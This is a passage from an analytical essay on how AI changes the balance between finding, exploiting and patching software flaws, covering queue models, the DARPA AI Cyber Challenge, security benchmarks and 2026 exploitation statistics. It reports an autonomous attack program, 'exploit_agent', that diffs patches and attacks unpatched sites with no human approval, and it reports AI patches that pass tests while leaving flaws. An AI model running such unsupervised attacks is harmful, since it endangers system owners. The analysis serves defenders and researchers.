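So a company must be able to fix flaws faster than they are discovered to shrink its backlog now, and faster than developers create flaws that need fixing to keep it small. One month's figure isn't enough to tell whether Mozilla's jump in Firefox security fixes in April 2026 began a temporary burst or a permanent increase. Even a temporary burst is dangerous if attackers have the same tool, since they can find the flaws the company hasn't fixed yet.

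In Faghani's model, a backlog does extra harm in two ways. An overloaded team gets worse at deciding which flaws are urgent, so serious ones wait behind trivial ones. Attackers also use AI to build exploits faster, so each flaw is exposed for longer. He defines this exposure as the time needed to fix the flaw minus the time needed to build a reliable exploit, or zero if the fix comes first. This is close to the lead-time gap for a single flaw, but it leaves out the time an attacker needs to reach a target.

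### A simulated company and a claim about segmentation

Faghani then simulated companies with 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with AI making the search for flaws up to ten times faster. An attacker who got into one system could spread to others through shared passwords and network connections, and systems with longer backlogs were easier to take over. The backlog and the number of compromised systems both grew as the search got faster.

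He also compared ways of limiting the damage in a network where a few hubs connect to many other systems. Searching was eight times faster than normal, and he averaged the results of 32 runs. In one scenario the company doubled its fixing capacity. In another it cut the strength of every connection between systems by 60%, a measure called *segmentation* that makes it harder for an intruder to move around.

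| Scenario | Backlog | Compromised systems, weighted by importance | Size of the cascade | Time steps until 20% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled fixing capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.587 | 2.41 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.790 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.548 | 2.38 |

In the paper's table, doubling fixing capacity did better than segmentation on every measure, by much more than the margins of error. This is the reverse of the abstract's claim that in networks dominated by hubs, segmentation can reduce the spread of an attack more effectively than faster fixing alone. Adding segmentation to faster fixing only slightly reduced the number of compromised systems and did not lengthen the time before the attack became serious. Faghani cautions that segmentation need not always do better, and says it does when searching is very fast, hubs dominate and connections are strong.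 But the table comes from a hub-dominated network with very fast searching.

A possible reason is that nobody in the simulation, as he describes it, ever cleans a compromised system. Elsewhere in the paper, he proves that an attack dies out if defenders contain compromised systems faster than the attack spreads. If each compromised system would infect two others before somebody contained it, segmentation that cuts transmission by 60% would lower that number to 0.8, and the attack would die out as an epidemic does. Without containment, segmentation can only delay the spread.

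The simulated company can also barely defend itself. In every scenario, attackers compromise a fifth of its systems, weighted by importance, within about two of the 70 time steps. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for or against isolating machines in real networks.

### Attackers who attract other attackers

In the queue model, attackers exploit each flaw only once. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* describes flaws that attract many attackers. After somebody discovers a flaw, each active attacker draws in others and leaves after using the flaw once. This is a branching process, a type of model also used for family trees and epidemics. The quantity of interest is the average number of times attackers exploit a flaw before defenders patch it.

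In the paper's example, each attacker attracts new ones at a rate of 0.4 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25. They can patch 1 flaw per unit of time, but 0.8 new ones appear in that time, so their spare patching capacity is 0.2. The average number of exploits is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the spare capacity. Both conditions hold here, and the formula gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw.

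The paper then doubles the rate at which flaws attract attackers, the rate at which defenders discover flaws, and patching capacity. The crowd now grows at 0.55, faster than defenders discover flaws, and the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. Each flaw still suffers a finite number of exploits. But the crowd using a flaw grows faster than the chance that it remains undiscovered falls, so a few flaws that defenders overlook for a very long time push the average up without limit.

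The table applies the paper's formula to two more cases. They differ only in which rates AI doubles.

| What doubles | Crowd growth | Discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 34 |
| Attraction, discovery, patching | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Infinite |
| Attraction, discovery, patching, speed of exploitation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
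| All of these and the creation of flaws | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 34 |

The paper's infinite result depends on a strange assumption, that AI makes flaws more attractive to attackers without letting each attacker exploit them faster. When every rate doubles, the average stays at 34 exploits per flaw, but flaws appear twice as often, so exploits per unit of time also double. This matches the queue model, in which speeding everything up fourfold quadruples the number of exploits.

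The low figure of 6.6 isn't reassuring either, because it depends on attackers leaving after one exploit, so that faster exploitation reduces their number. A criminal with a working exploit has good reason to use it on other victims. The infinite figure depends on a doubtful assumption too, that the number of attackers never stops growing. The paper also includes a version in which attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, and there the average is always finite.

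The paper concludes that defenders with a fixed budget for finding and patching flaws do best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity, since the slower of the two sets the limit. Proportional improvements can also change which one sets the limit, as happened when patching was the limit before the doubling and discovery was the limit after it. With the paper's numbers, if attackers become twice as capable, defenders need to become more than 2.2 times as capable to keep the average finite.

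### What the models need from data

Models with invented rates can still test general claims. In these models, equal speed-ups make exploits quadruple in some cases and almost vanish in others, so anyone who says that they always leave the balance unchanged, or always favour attackers, has to explain the exceptions. But we can't use a model to work out which case we are in until somebody measures the rates.

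Only one of these models has been seriously compared with real data. Yun and colleagues used records of 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects from December 2016 to May 2024. A more general version of their queue model, fitted separately to ten phases of the data, closely reproduced the number of flaws open at a time. Very long delays before a fix were much more common than the simple version of the model would predict. These delays matter for defenders because they give attackers more time.

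The records contain no exploits, however, so they can't test the part of the model that describes how attackers respond to a longer queue. They also give the date a project fixed a flaw, which may be long before users install the new version. The data therefore support the model's description of how projects build up and clear backlogs, but not its predictions about AI-assisted attacks.

The same data suggest that defenders could gain from better scheduling as well as from speed. Yun and colleagues trained a program to decide when to patch, using the same total patching effort as the projects had. It shifted more of that effort to times when the queue was long, which cut the average number of open flaws by 45%, from about 268 to 147. Real teams may not manage this, because maintainers can't save hours from a quiet month for a busy one.

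The reduction of over 90% reported in the paper's abstract is even less realistic. It comes from a test in which the program could patch as often as once every six minutes, about 146 times the average rate at which flaws arrived. The program made as many patches in total as the projects did, but it could make them faster at any given moment.

Faghani calls his simulation synthetic and lists records that could replace its invented numbers. Companies could estimate their fixing capacity from how fast they have closed past repair requests, and the effect of AI by comparing how many flaws their tests find with and without it. A large company could therefore check whether it meets the backlog condition. The attackers' rates are harder to estimate because defenders see only the attacks they detect.

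## Experiments that compare AI attack and AI defence

Experiments can measure some of the rates missing from the models. Researchers can plant a known number of flaws in a program, have the same AI both attack and defend it, and count how often each side succeeds.

### One model on both sides

*Cybersecurity AI*, the October 2025 study behind the claim of near-parity, reports the most direct test. The test consisted of 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking legally. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers containing security flaws. Each team had two AI agents working at the same time, one trying to break into the opponents' computer and the other trying to secure its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The matches produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

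| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the opponents' machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repairs at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repairs a flaw and the service never goes down | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and no attacker gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did much better than attackers under the easiest definition of defence. If the agents were equally good at both jobs, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The defenders' lead disappeared when a repair also had to keep the service running, and attackers were ahead under the strictest definition.

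The researchers call this near-parity because neither of the last two defence rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. But with only 46 attempts, a test can easily miss a real difference. Under the strictest definition, the 95% range for the attackers' lead runs from −3.6 to 29.7 percentage points, which is compatible with both equality and a large advantage for attackers.

The match-by-match results suggest that repairing one flaw did little to keep attackers out. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines on which the defender had repaired at least one flaw, and into 5 of the other 21. They may have got in before the repair or through a different flaw. Repairs may still have helped, because machines with obvious flaws are easier for both attackers and defenders. But whether a defender repaired at least one flaw is a poor measure of safety, since an attacker needs only one.

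Outages were more common on repaired machines, with service interrupted on 14 of 25, compared with 7 of the other 21. The researchers saw defending agents break services by changing settings unrelated to a flaw, such as those for remote login.

Other features of the contest may have held attackers back. Breaking in is usually the start of a longer attack, and 15 minutes leaves little time for the rest. Only one team took full control of the opponents' machine, and 12 of the 23 matches ended in a draw. People had to step in at times to redirect the agents, so the results don't show what either side's agents could do alone. The model is now well over a year old, and nobody can repeat the experiment exactly because Hack The Box closed this type of contest in June 2025.

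### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Systems from seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human help, searching real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. A system earned points for an input that made the program fail, which proves that a flaw exists, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw. The systems did not attack one another, so the final compares finding flaws with fixing them rather than attack with defence.

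In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, AI systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). News reports often give 77% and 61% instead. Those figures come from the slides announcing the results, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which used a total of 70 planted flaws that DARPA later corrected to 63. The corrected article, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), gives the right percentages but describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems found. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

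Both pairs of percentages are combined results for all seven finalists, so a flaw counts as found if any one system found it. Single systems had much lower results. Trail of Bits' Buttercup, which came second, found 28 flaws and patched 19, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. If all of these were planted flaws, Buttercup found 44% and patched 30%. A defender who uses one such tool should expect results closer to Buttercup's than to DARPA's headline figure. The teams have agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use, so defenders and attackers could both run several.

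DARPA also reports that teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. A "task" is any success that earned points, including a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together, so $152 is not the price of a repaired flaw. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and AI, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one of them patched. That figure overstates what a single buyer would pay, because seven systems were searching the same code. Even so, a repair that costs a few thousand dollars and takes less than a day would be a great improvement for many software developers.

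Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a group that includes finalists and organisers, give the most detailed analysis of the final in *SoK*. They found that reliability decided the result as much as clever AI did. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, largely because the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Some teams also missed easy flaws for mundane reasons, such as running out of disk space while preparing a large program for testing.

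Many of the planted flaws were not very hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it fail, and it found 34 of the 63. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that improvement to language models. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, 12 of which the systems patched. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams found 83 more in live software between the final and the following March.

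### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

*BountyBench* (2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many AI systems. It uses 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each flaw, researchers tested whether an AI agent could detect it, exploit it and patch it. Agents did well at exploiting and patching flaws that the researchers had described to them, but had trouble detecting new ones.

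EVMbench tests AI agents on 120 flaws in *smart contracts*, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. As *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains, it tests detection, patching and exploitation separately. In detection, agents write a report on the code, which another model compares with the known flaws. In patching, they must change the code so that the attack fails and the original tests still pass. In exploitation, they attack a private copy of the blockchain. The original EVMbench study tested eight models in 14 configurations and concluded that the main bottleneck was finding flaws, rather than fixing or exploiting them.

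If finding a flaw is the hard part, the side that searches first has the advantage. Before release, that side is the developer, as Buterin argues, but neither side has a head start on code already in use.

Newer models are much better at discovery. The most recent scores come from *CWE-bench*, in which Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 250 tasks in November 2026. They planted flaws in real open-source programs and gave each agent the code and a description of the threats to the system. Agents did not know what type of flaw to look for, where it was or how many places needed repair. They had one hour and no internet access. A repair passed only if it blocked the attack and kept the program's existing functions working.

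| Model | Passes on a single attempt | Passes at least once in four attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

The leading agents can therefore find and repair most of these flaws without a hint, at a price a small developer could pay. DeepSeek's price of four cents also makes good tools affordable for nearly any attacker. Refusals count as failures, so the scores may understate how much a model could help a defender who has access with fewer safety filters. But researchers planted these flaws one type at a time, and flaws in real programs may be subtler.

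The results also help answer whether two runs of one model find the same flaws, which the arguments and models left open. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four attempts on 132 tasks, some but not all on 66, and none on the other 52. From these counts, we can calculate that a given run passes a task that a second run fails on between 7% and 9% of tasks. If runs were unrelated, the search model's formula p(1 − p), with p = 67.1%, would give 22%.

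Separate runs of the same model overlap far more than chance would predict, which helps a developer who searches first. The overlap is smaller if the attacker uses a different model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed on every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra passed 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 always failed. The three highest-scoring agents together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, compared with 198 for the best one alone. A defender should therefore search with several models, since an attacker may choose any of them.

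A run passed only if it both found the flaw and repaired it properly, so some failed runs may have found the flaw but written a bad patch. An attacker only needs to find the flaw, and the overlap in discovery alone could be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 measure attack only. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real flaws and gave them an input that triggers each one. The strongest models turned a "non-trivial fraction" of the flaws into working exploits, though the task remained difficult. Their success rate can't be compared with the scores on CWE-bench, because the agents didn't have to locate the flaws themselves.

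*CyberBinGym* (2026) examines the danger that a published patch creates for people who haven't installed it. Agents received compiled programs without source code. When they were given the patched version as well as the vulnerable one, they succeeded on five of 20 tasks instead of two. The sample is small, but the result supports the earlier point that attackers can learn from a fix. Older standard safeguards also helped. When the researchers turned them on in the compiled programs, the agent could exploit only 2 of 20 flaws that it had exploited without them.

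Both teams used models with their safety restrictions switched off, so the results measure what the models can do. A criminal with an ordinary account might have less success.

### What counts as a correct patch

An attacker knows at once whether an exploit works, but a defender can't be as sure about a patch, because a program that no longer crashes may still contain the flaw or may have lost a feature customers need. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that this difference is one reason researchers have measured attack more than defence.

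Researchers use several checks to judge a patch, each of which can miss something.

| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The input that proved the flaw no longer crashes the program | Other inputs that reach the same flaw |
| Many related inputs no longer crash it either | Features that the patch removed or changed |
| The project's own tests still pass | Behaviour that no test covers |
| On normal inputs, the program gives the same output as a version with a known good fix | Inputs that nobody tried |
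| An expert reads the patch | Subtle mistakes, and it takes the expert's time |

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these checks matter by giving eleven agents 213 tasks in C and C++, each with an input that crashed the program. On average, the agents' patches stopped that crash in 83.1% of tasks but passed all the automatic checks in only 45.3%. Patches from the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97.2% of tasks, also survived related crashing inputs in 81.7%, and passed every check in 59.2%.

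The most common mistake was to stop the crash without fixing its cause. In mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, one part of the program produced faulty instructions, and another part crashed when it tried to carry them out. The human fix corrected the part that produced the instructions. The AI's fix added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped the reported crash, but the program still produced faulty instructions and could crash elsewhere. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, 41 were incomplete local checks of this kind. In another case, an agent stopped a crash in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code where it occurred, which also removed a useful feature.

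Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was far from the crash, so the best agent's 59% success rate is not what to expect on ordinary flaws. Money doesn't appear to limit the agents' performance. When the researchers raised the budget from $5 to $25 a task, the best agent's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that none of the eleven agents solved.

Shen and colleagues also cast doubt on scores from an earlier benchmark of publicly known flaws, where Codex passed 97.3% of tasks. They found that about a quarter of agents' patches there were nearly identical to the fixes that developers had published, which the models had probably seen in training. To prevent such copying, they moved flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. Near-copies then almost disappeared. Defenders facing a newly discovered flaw have no published fix to copy either,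 so the lower scores on the modified tasks are more relevant.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem by having people read the patches. They gave the planted flaws from DARPA's final, along with inputs that triggered them, to two AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and a simple agent built for repairing flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57 were wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without removing its cause. One made an image program produce the wrong colours at the edges, and another introduced a memory leak.

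Running both agents cost about $341 in total, while checking their patches took one person two weeks. At that ratio, writing a patch is no longer the most expensive part of repairing software, and a company that gets a better model may just end up with more patches for its reviewers to check.

The finalists' own systems usually did better than these agents. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct. All of Shellphish's were correct, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws the system attempted. For two other teams, the figures were only 32% and 23%, mostly because their systems submitted many bad patches for one or two challenges. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the repaired program, or have a model criticise its own work. So better checking can reduce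 the number of incorrect patches without a better model.

The rules of the final penalised wrong patches only lightly. A team whose submissions were right only half the time lost about 6% of its score on a challenge. In a hospital, a wrong patch can be worse than none, because staff believe the machine is safe and stop watching it.

The best checks in these studies also depend on a correct version of the program, which defenders don't have. Shen and colleagues could compare a repaired program with a correct version because they had written the correct fix beforehand. A developer with a newly discovered flaw can only compare the repaired program with the broken one, whose behaviour may need to change. Even with the correct version, automatic checks missed some incomplete repairs. When Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that had passed every check, they found that about 7% left part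 of the cause unrepaired.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the CWE-bench tasks in four attempts, but a defender benefits from four attempts only if something identifies the correct one. Hidden tests do this on the benchmark, whereas in a company a reviewer might have to choose among four plausible patches.

Human developers also write bad patches. Shen and colleagues found that some official security fixes did not remove the cause of the flaw, and they discarded those tasks. The two studies show that passing the usual tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They don't show that AI patches are worse than human ones, because neither group of researchers measured how often people would fail on the same tasks.

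### What the tests leave out

In the hospital example, defenders needed 10 days to find, confirm and fix a flaw, and 40 days to release and install the patch. The experiments deal almost entirely with the work done in the first 10 days. DARPA's 45-minute figure covers the time until a system submitted a patch to the judges, and no customer installed a patch during the final. A patch passes CWE-bench if the program works in a sealed test environment, where no other software depends on it.

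The live contest is a partial exception, because repairs there took effect immediately on a running machine. But each defending agent had the administrator's password, managed one computer, and could change it without permission. The outages that followed many repairs suggest why real owners seek approval for changes and test them first. An experiment that included those steps would probably show fewer outages and slower repairs.

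These experiments also largely leave out old software. DARPA's organisers used open-source programs that came with the tools needed to build and test them. Even so, Team Atlanta's system ran out of time on one flaw in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, because rebuilding the program used up most of the 30-minute limit. An AI that repairs source code would have little to work with on a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has closed and whose source code nobody can find.

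The tests also leave out the people who defend networks, who can notice an intruder, disconnect a machine or restore a backup without needing a patch. The benchmarks probably make attacks look easier than they are, because an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, get past a firewall or avoid an alarm. The live contest gave attackers an opponent, but it was another copy of the same model with 15 minutes to prepare.

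## How fast software flaws are exploited and how fast they are patched

The contests and benchmarks leave out the owners who have to install a patch. Evidence about owners comes from records of break-ins and scans of working computers. The two most discussed figures are published yearly. Google estimates the average time-to-exploit, and the US telecoms company Verizon estimates how long organisations take to finish patching. These figures measure such different things that the difference between them is of little use as a measure of the lead-time gap.

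### Two clocks that start and stop in different places

Mandiant, Google's unit that investigates break-ins, tracks the mean time-to-exploit for software flaws. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Zafran's *Google confirms AI built a zero day for mass exploitation*. It fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, which Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes as a sign that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. Some outlets print the 2025 figure as 7, without the minus sign, which wrongly implies that defenders had an average of a week to patch before exploitation began.

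CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* quotes Verizon's 2026 report on how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with these flaws. The median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%.

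| | Google's time-to-exploit | Verizon's time to full patching |
|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | −7 days (2025, estimated) | 43 days (year to October 2025) |
| Kind of average | Mean | Median |
| Clock starts | When the developer releases the patch | Apparently when a scan detects the flaw |
| Clock stops | At the first known attack on anyone | When the organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere |
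| Flaws covered | Flaws that Google knows attackers exploited | Flaws on CISA's list |

Subtracting gives 43 − (−7) = 50 days, but this is misleading because one very early attack can make the mean negative even when most attacks come after the patch. In an invented example, attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, and the first attacks come on days −120, −30, −5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 25 and 30, counting from the release of each patch. The mean is −7, the same as Google's estimate, but the median is day 3 and seven of the ten attacks come after the patch. Without the flaw that attackers used in secret for four months, the mean would be about 5.6 days.

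A negative mean time-to-exploit also depends as much on developers and investigators as on attackers. It falls further when developers take longer to fix a zero-day that attackers are already using, or when investigators discover that an attack began earlier than previously thought. If AI helped developers fix zero-days sooner, time-to-exploit would rise towards zero, which could be mistaken for attackers slowing down.

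Google measures the time until a flaw is first used against anyone. If a spy uses it against one ministry, the measurement ends there, even though criminals may not try the same flaw on a hospital for weeks. Subtracting Google's figure from Verizon's therefore overstates the gap for a typical system owner. If Verizon measures patching time from a scan, its figure understates the gap, because the scan may come days after the patch is released.

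Verizon's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, most cases have no completion time, so a median across all cases wouldn't exist. The 43 days probably describe only the cases that organisations fully fixed, so the typical wait is longer. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* also mistakenly calls Verizon's median a mean.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of only 9 days from detection to repair, the same as in earlier years. Saeed Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with over a billion records of flaws and repairs. The records count each flaw on each machine separately, so 9 days is probably the usual wait for one machine, and 43 days the wait until the last machine is repaired. The 43-day figure is the relevant one for a hospital that has repaired 95 of its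 100 machines.

### Patching slowed down before the surge in AI discovery

Abbasi's records show why full patching took longer. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of affected instances were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. Owners were back to their 2023 speed after two years of improvement. About 9% of instances, roughly 47 million, stayed open with no sign of repair.

Over the same year, the total number of instances rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Based on these figures, owners repaired about 216 million instances within four weeks in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025. These repairs rose by nearly 60% while total instances rose by 78%, so owners fell behind, as Faghani's backlog model describes.

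Abbasi concludes that people can repair flaws only so fast, however much more is spent on staff or tools, and that only automatic repair can close the gap. The data don't support a fixed limit. Owners got faster in 2023 and again in 2024, and the amount they repaired rose sharply even in the bad year. Qualys also sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Some of the growth in instances may reflect more machines in its data. But individual owners did have more to patch. Verizon found that the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier.

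AI-assisted discovery can't explain much of this, because Verizon's data end in October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was before the surge in AI vulnerability research and attributes the problem to slow patching. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that AI is speeding up attacks from months to hours, but the patching figures can't show whether this is true. Mandiant's investigators, who handled the break-ins behind the −7 days figure, did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Kutscher writes that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

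### The flood of disclosures in 2026

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones for 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both 2026 counts are roughly double that 2025 total.

Forecasters had expected less growth. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) put its median forecast for 2026 at about 59,000 CVEs, with 118,000 at the top of its range, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). By June, FIRST expected about 66,000.

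Some of the growth in CVEs has little to do with increased danger. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) explains that GitHub and VulnCheck both added old flaws to the catalogue during the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, notes that more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, so the total rises even if nobody finds more flaws. Automatic numbering also adds to the total. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* cites Google's example of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which had about 5,000 CVEs. Google saw no exploited zero-day among them.

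Epoch AI, a research institute, tried to remove this noise by counting only high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 large organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and the Linux project. The count in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws on its own. Epoch AI attributes at least part of the increase to flaws becoming easier to find, and adds that people may also be looking harder.

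Figures from individual companies suggest the same. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year before, and that a Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11. Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433, so the developer found these flaws first, as Buterin hoped. Chrome also installs its updates automatically.

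The official totals also omit some of the defenders' most effective repairs. Companies that run software on their own servers often fix a flaw there without requesting a CVE number, and the fix protects every customer at once.

A doubled CVE count doesn't double the work for owners who install patches themselves, because they install many fixes together. One Oracle update can contain hundreds. FIRST says an organisation's workload depends more on how many different products it runs than on the number of flaws. It told teams that patch live systems to expect a steady load for the rest of 2026, and teams that maintain code to prepare for about double.

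### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

Finding more software flaws does not necessarily lead to more attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined both discovery and exploitation from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the 2026 disclosures, or about one in 431.

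Other organisations count very differently.

| Who counts | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to August | 141 |
| Zero Day Clock, combining several catalogues | January to August | 674 |
| VulnCheck | January to mid-November | 1,363 |

VulnCheck's monthly rate is about seven times Google's, probably because the two catalogues accept different evidence and watch different software. Both also date a flaw by when they listed it, so this year's additions may include flaws that developers disclosed years ago. For reasons like these, Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones.

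VulnCheck reports that the share of recorded flaws that are exploited has held steady at about 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Because the total has doubled, a steady share means that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, though people often quote the steadiness as good news. At 1.4%, the 48,150 flaws of 2025 would include about 670 exploited ones, half of this year's figure.

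Two other measures show no increase. Business Standard reported in July that additions to CISA's list had not risen despite the record discoveries. The Next Web reports that roughly 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's exploited list within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. If those counts cover the same part of each year, attackers quickly exploited about as many new flaws as before, although they had twice as many to choose from.

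Google's data give the strongest sign of a real increase, because the rise is concentrated among serious flaws. Google rates a flaw as high risk if attackers could exploit it reliably and widely, with a direct effect on the target. Attackers exploited 75 such flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 28 in all of 2025, a fourfold rise in the monthly rate. The numbers are small, though, and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that a single criminal campaign or a developer's release schedule can move a monthly count.

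Exploited zero-days have not risen in the same way. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes this as stabilisation. In 2026 the monthly average rose from 8 to 11. Exploited *n-days*, flaws that already have a patch or a public description, rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, if Google's total of 18 a month includes the zero-days.

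On those figures, n-days account for about 60% of the increase. Google's researchers call this targeted use of serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", which is fair for most of the year. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 zero-days in August alone, so the other seven months must have averaged about 9, hardly more than in 2025. One month isn't enough to show whether the August figure was chance or the start of a trend.

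### A patch tells attackers where to look

The growth in n-days matters because developers help attackers when they publish a patch. Attackers can see which lines changed, so they no longer have to search the whole program for the flaw.

A developer can describe a fix vaguely, but anyone can still read the changed code. Delaying the patch is also risky, since somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. Open-source projects can lose their entire head start over attackers. In October 2026, a fix for the PHP programming language was public before its official release, so attackers could study it before most system owners had an update to install.

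People have compared patches by hand for decades, which is slow, skilled work. Language models are unusually well suited to it because there is so little to read. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that Google gives this as the reason attackers find AI more useful for n-days than for zero-days. The small experiment described earlier, in which agents did better when they had the patched version, is consistent with this.

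In November 2026 Google reported that its researchers had found an open server running a program they named exploit_agent, which used several language models. The program compared popular website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks, and launched them at sites that had not updated, without a person approving any of it. Google calls this the first time it has seen attackers use AI to find flaws and exploit them with no human involved. The server also held data stolen from victims, so at least some of the operator's attacks had worked.

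The case proves that at least one attacker has automated this step. It doesn't show how much faster the step became, or how many attackers can do the same. The software on the server attacked websites, whose code is often public and easy to compare. Google also says that AI tools create a lot of noticeable network activity, and that language models have given attackers made-up details and even nonexistent targets.

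Estimates of how quickly flaws are exploited vary widely, partly because they cover different flaws. VulnCheck's median time from publication of a flaw to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and has fallen further since the summer. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told reporters that the average time to exploit a flaw had dropped from 72 hours to 24. Mandiant's mean is below zero. When attackers first exploit a three-year-old flaw, it adds an entry of more than a thousand days to a list like VulnCheck's, while a company that tracks the first attempts on newly published flaws will measure hours.

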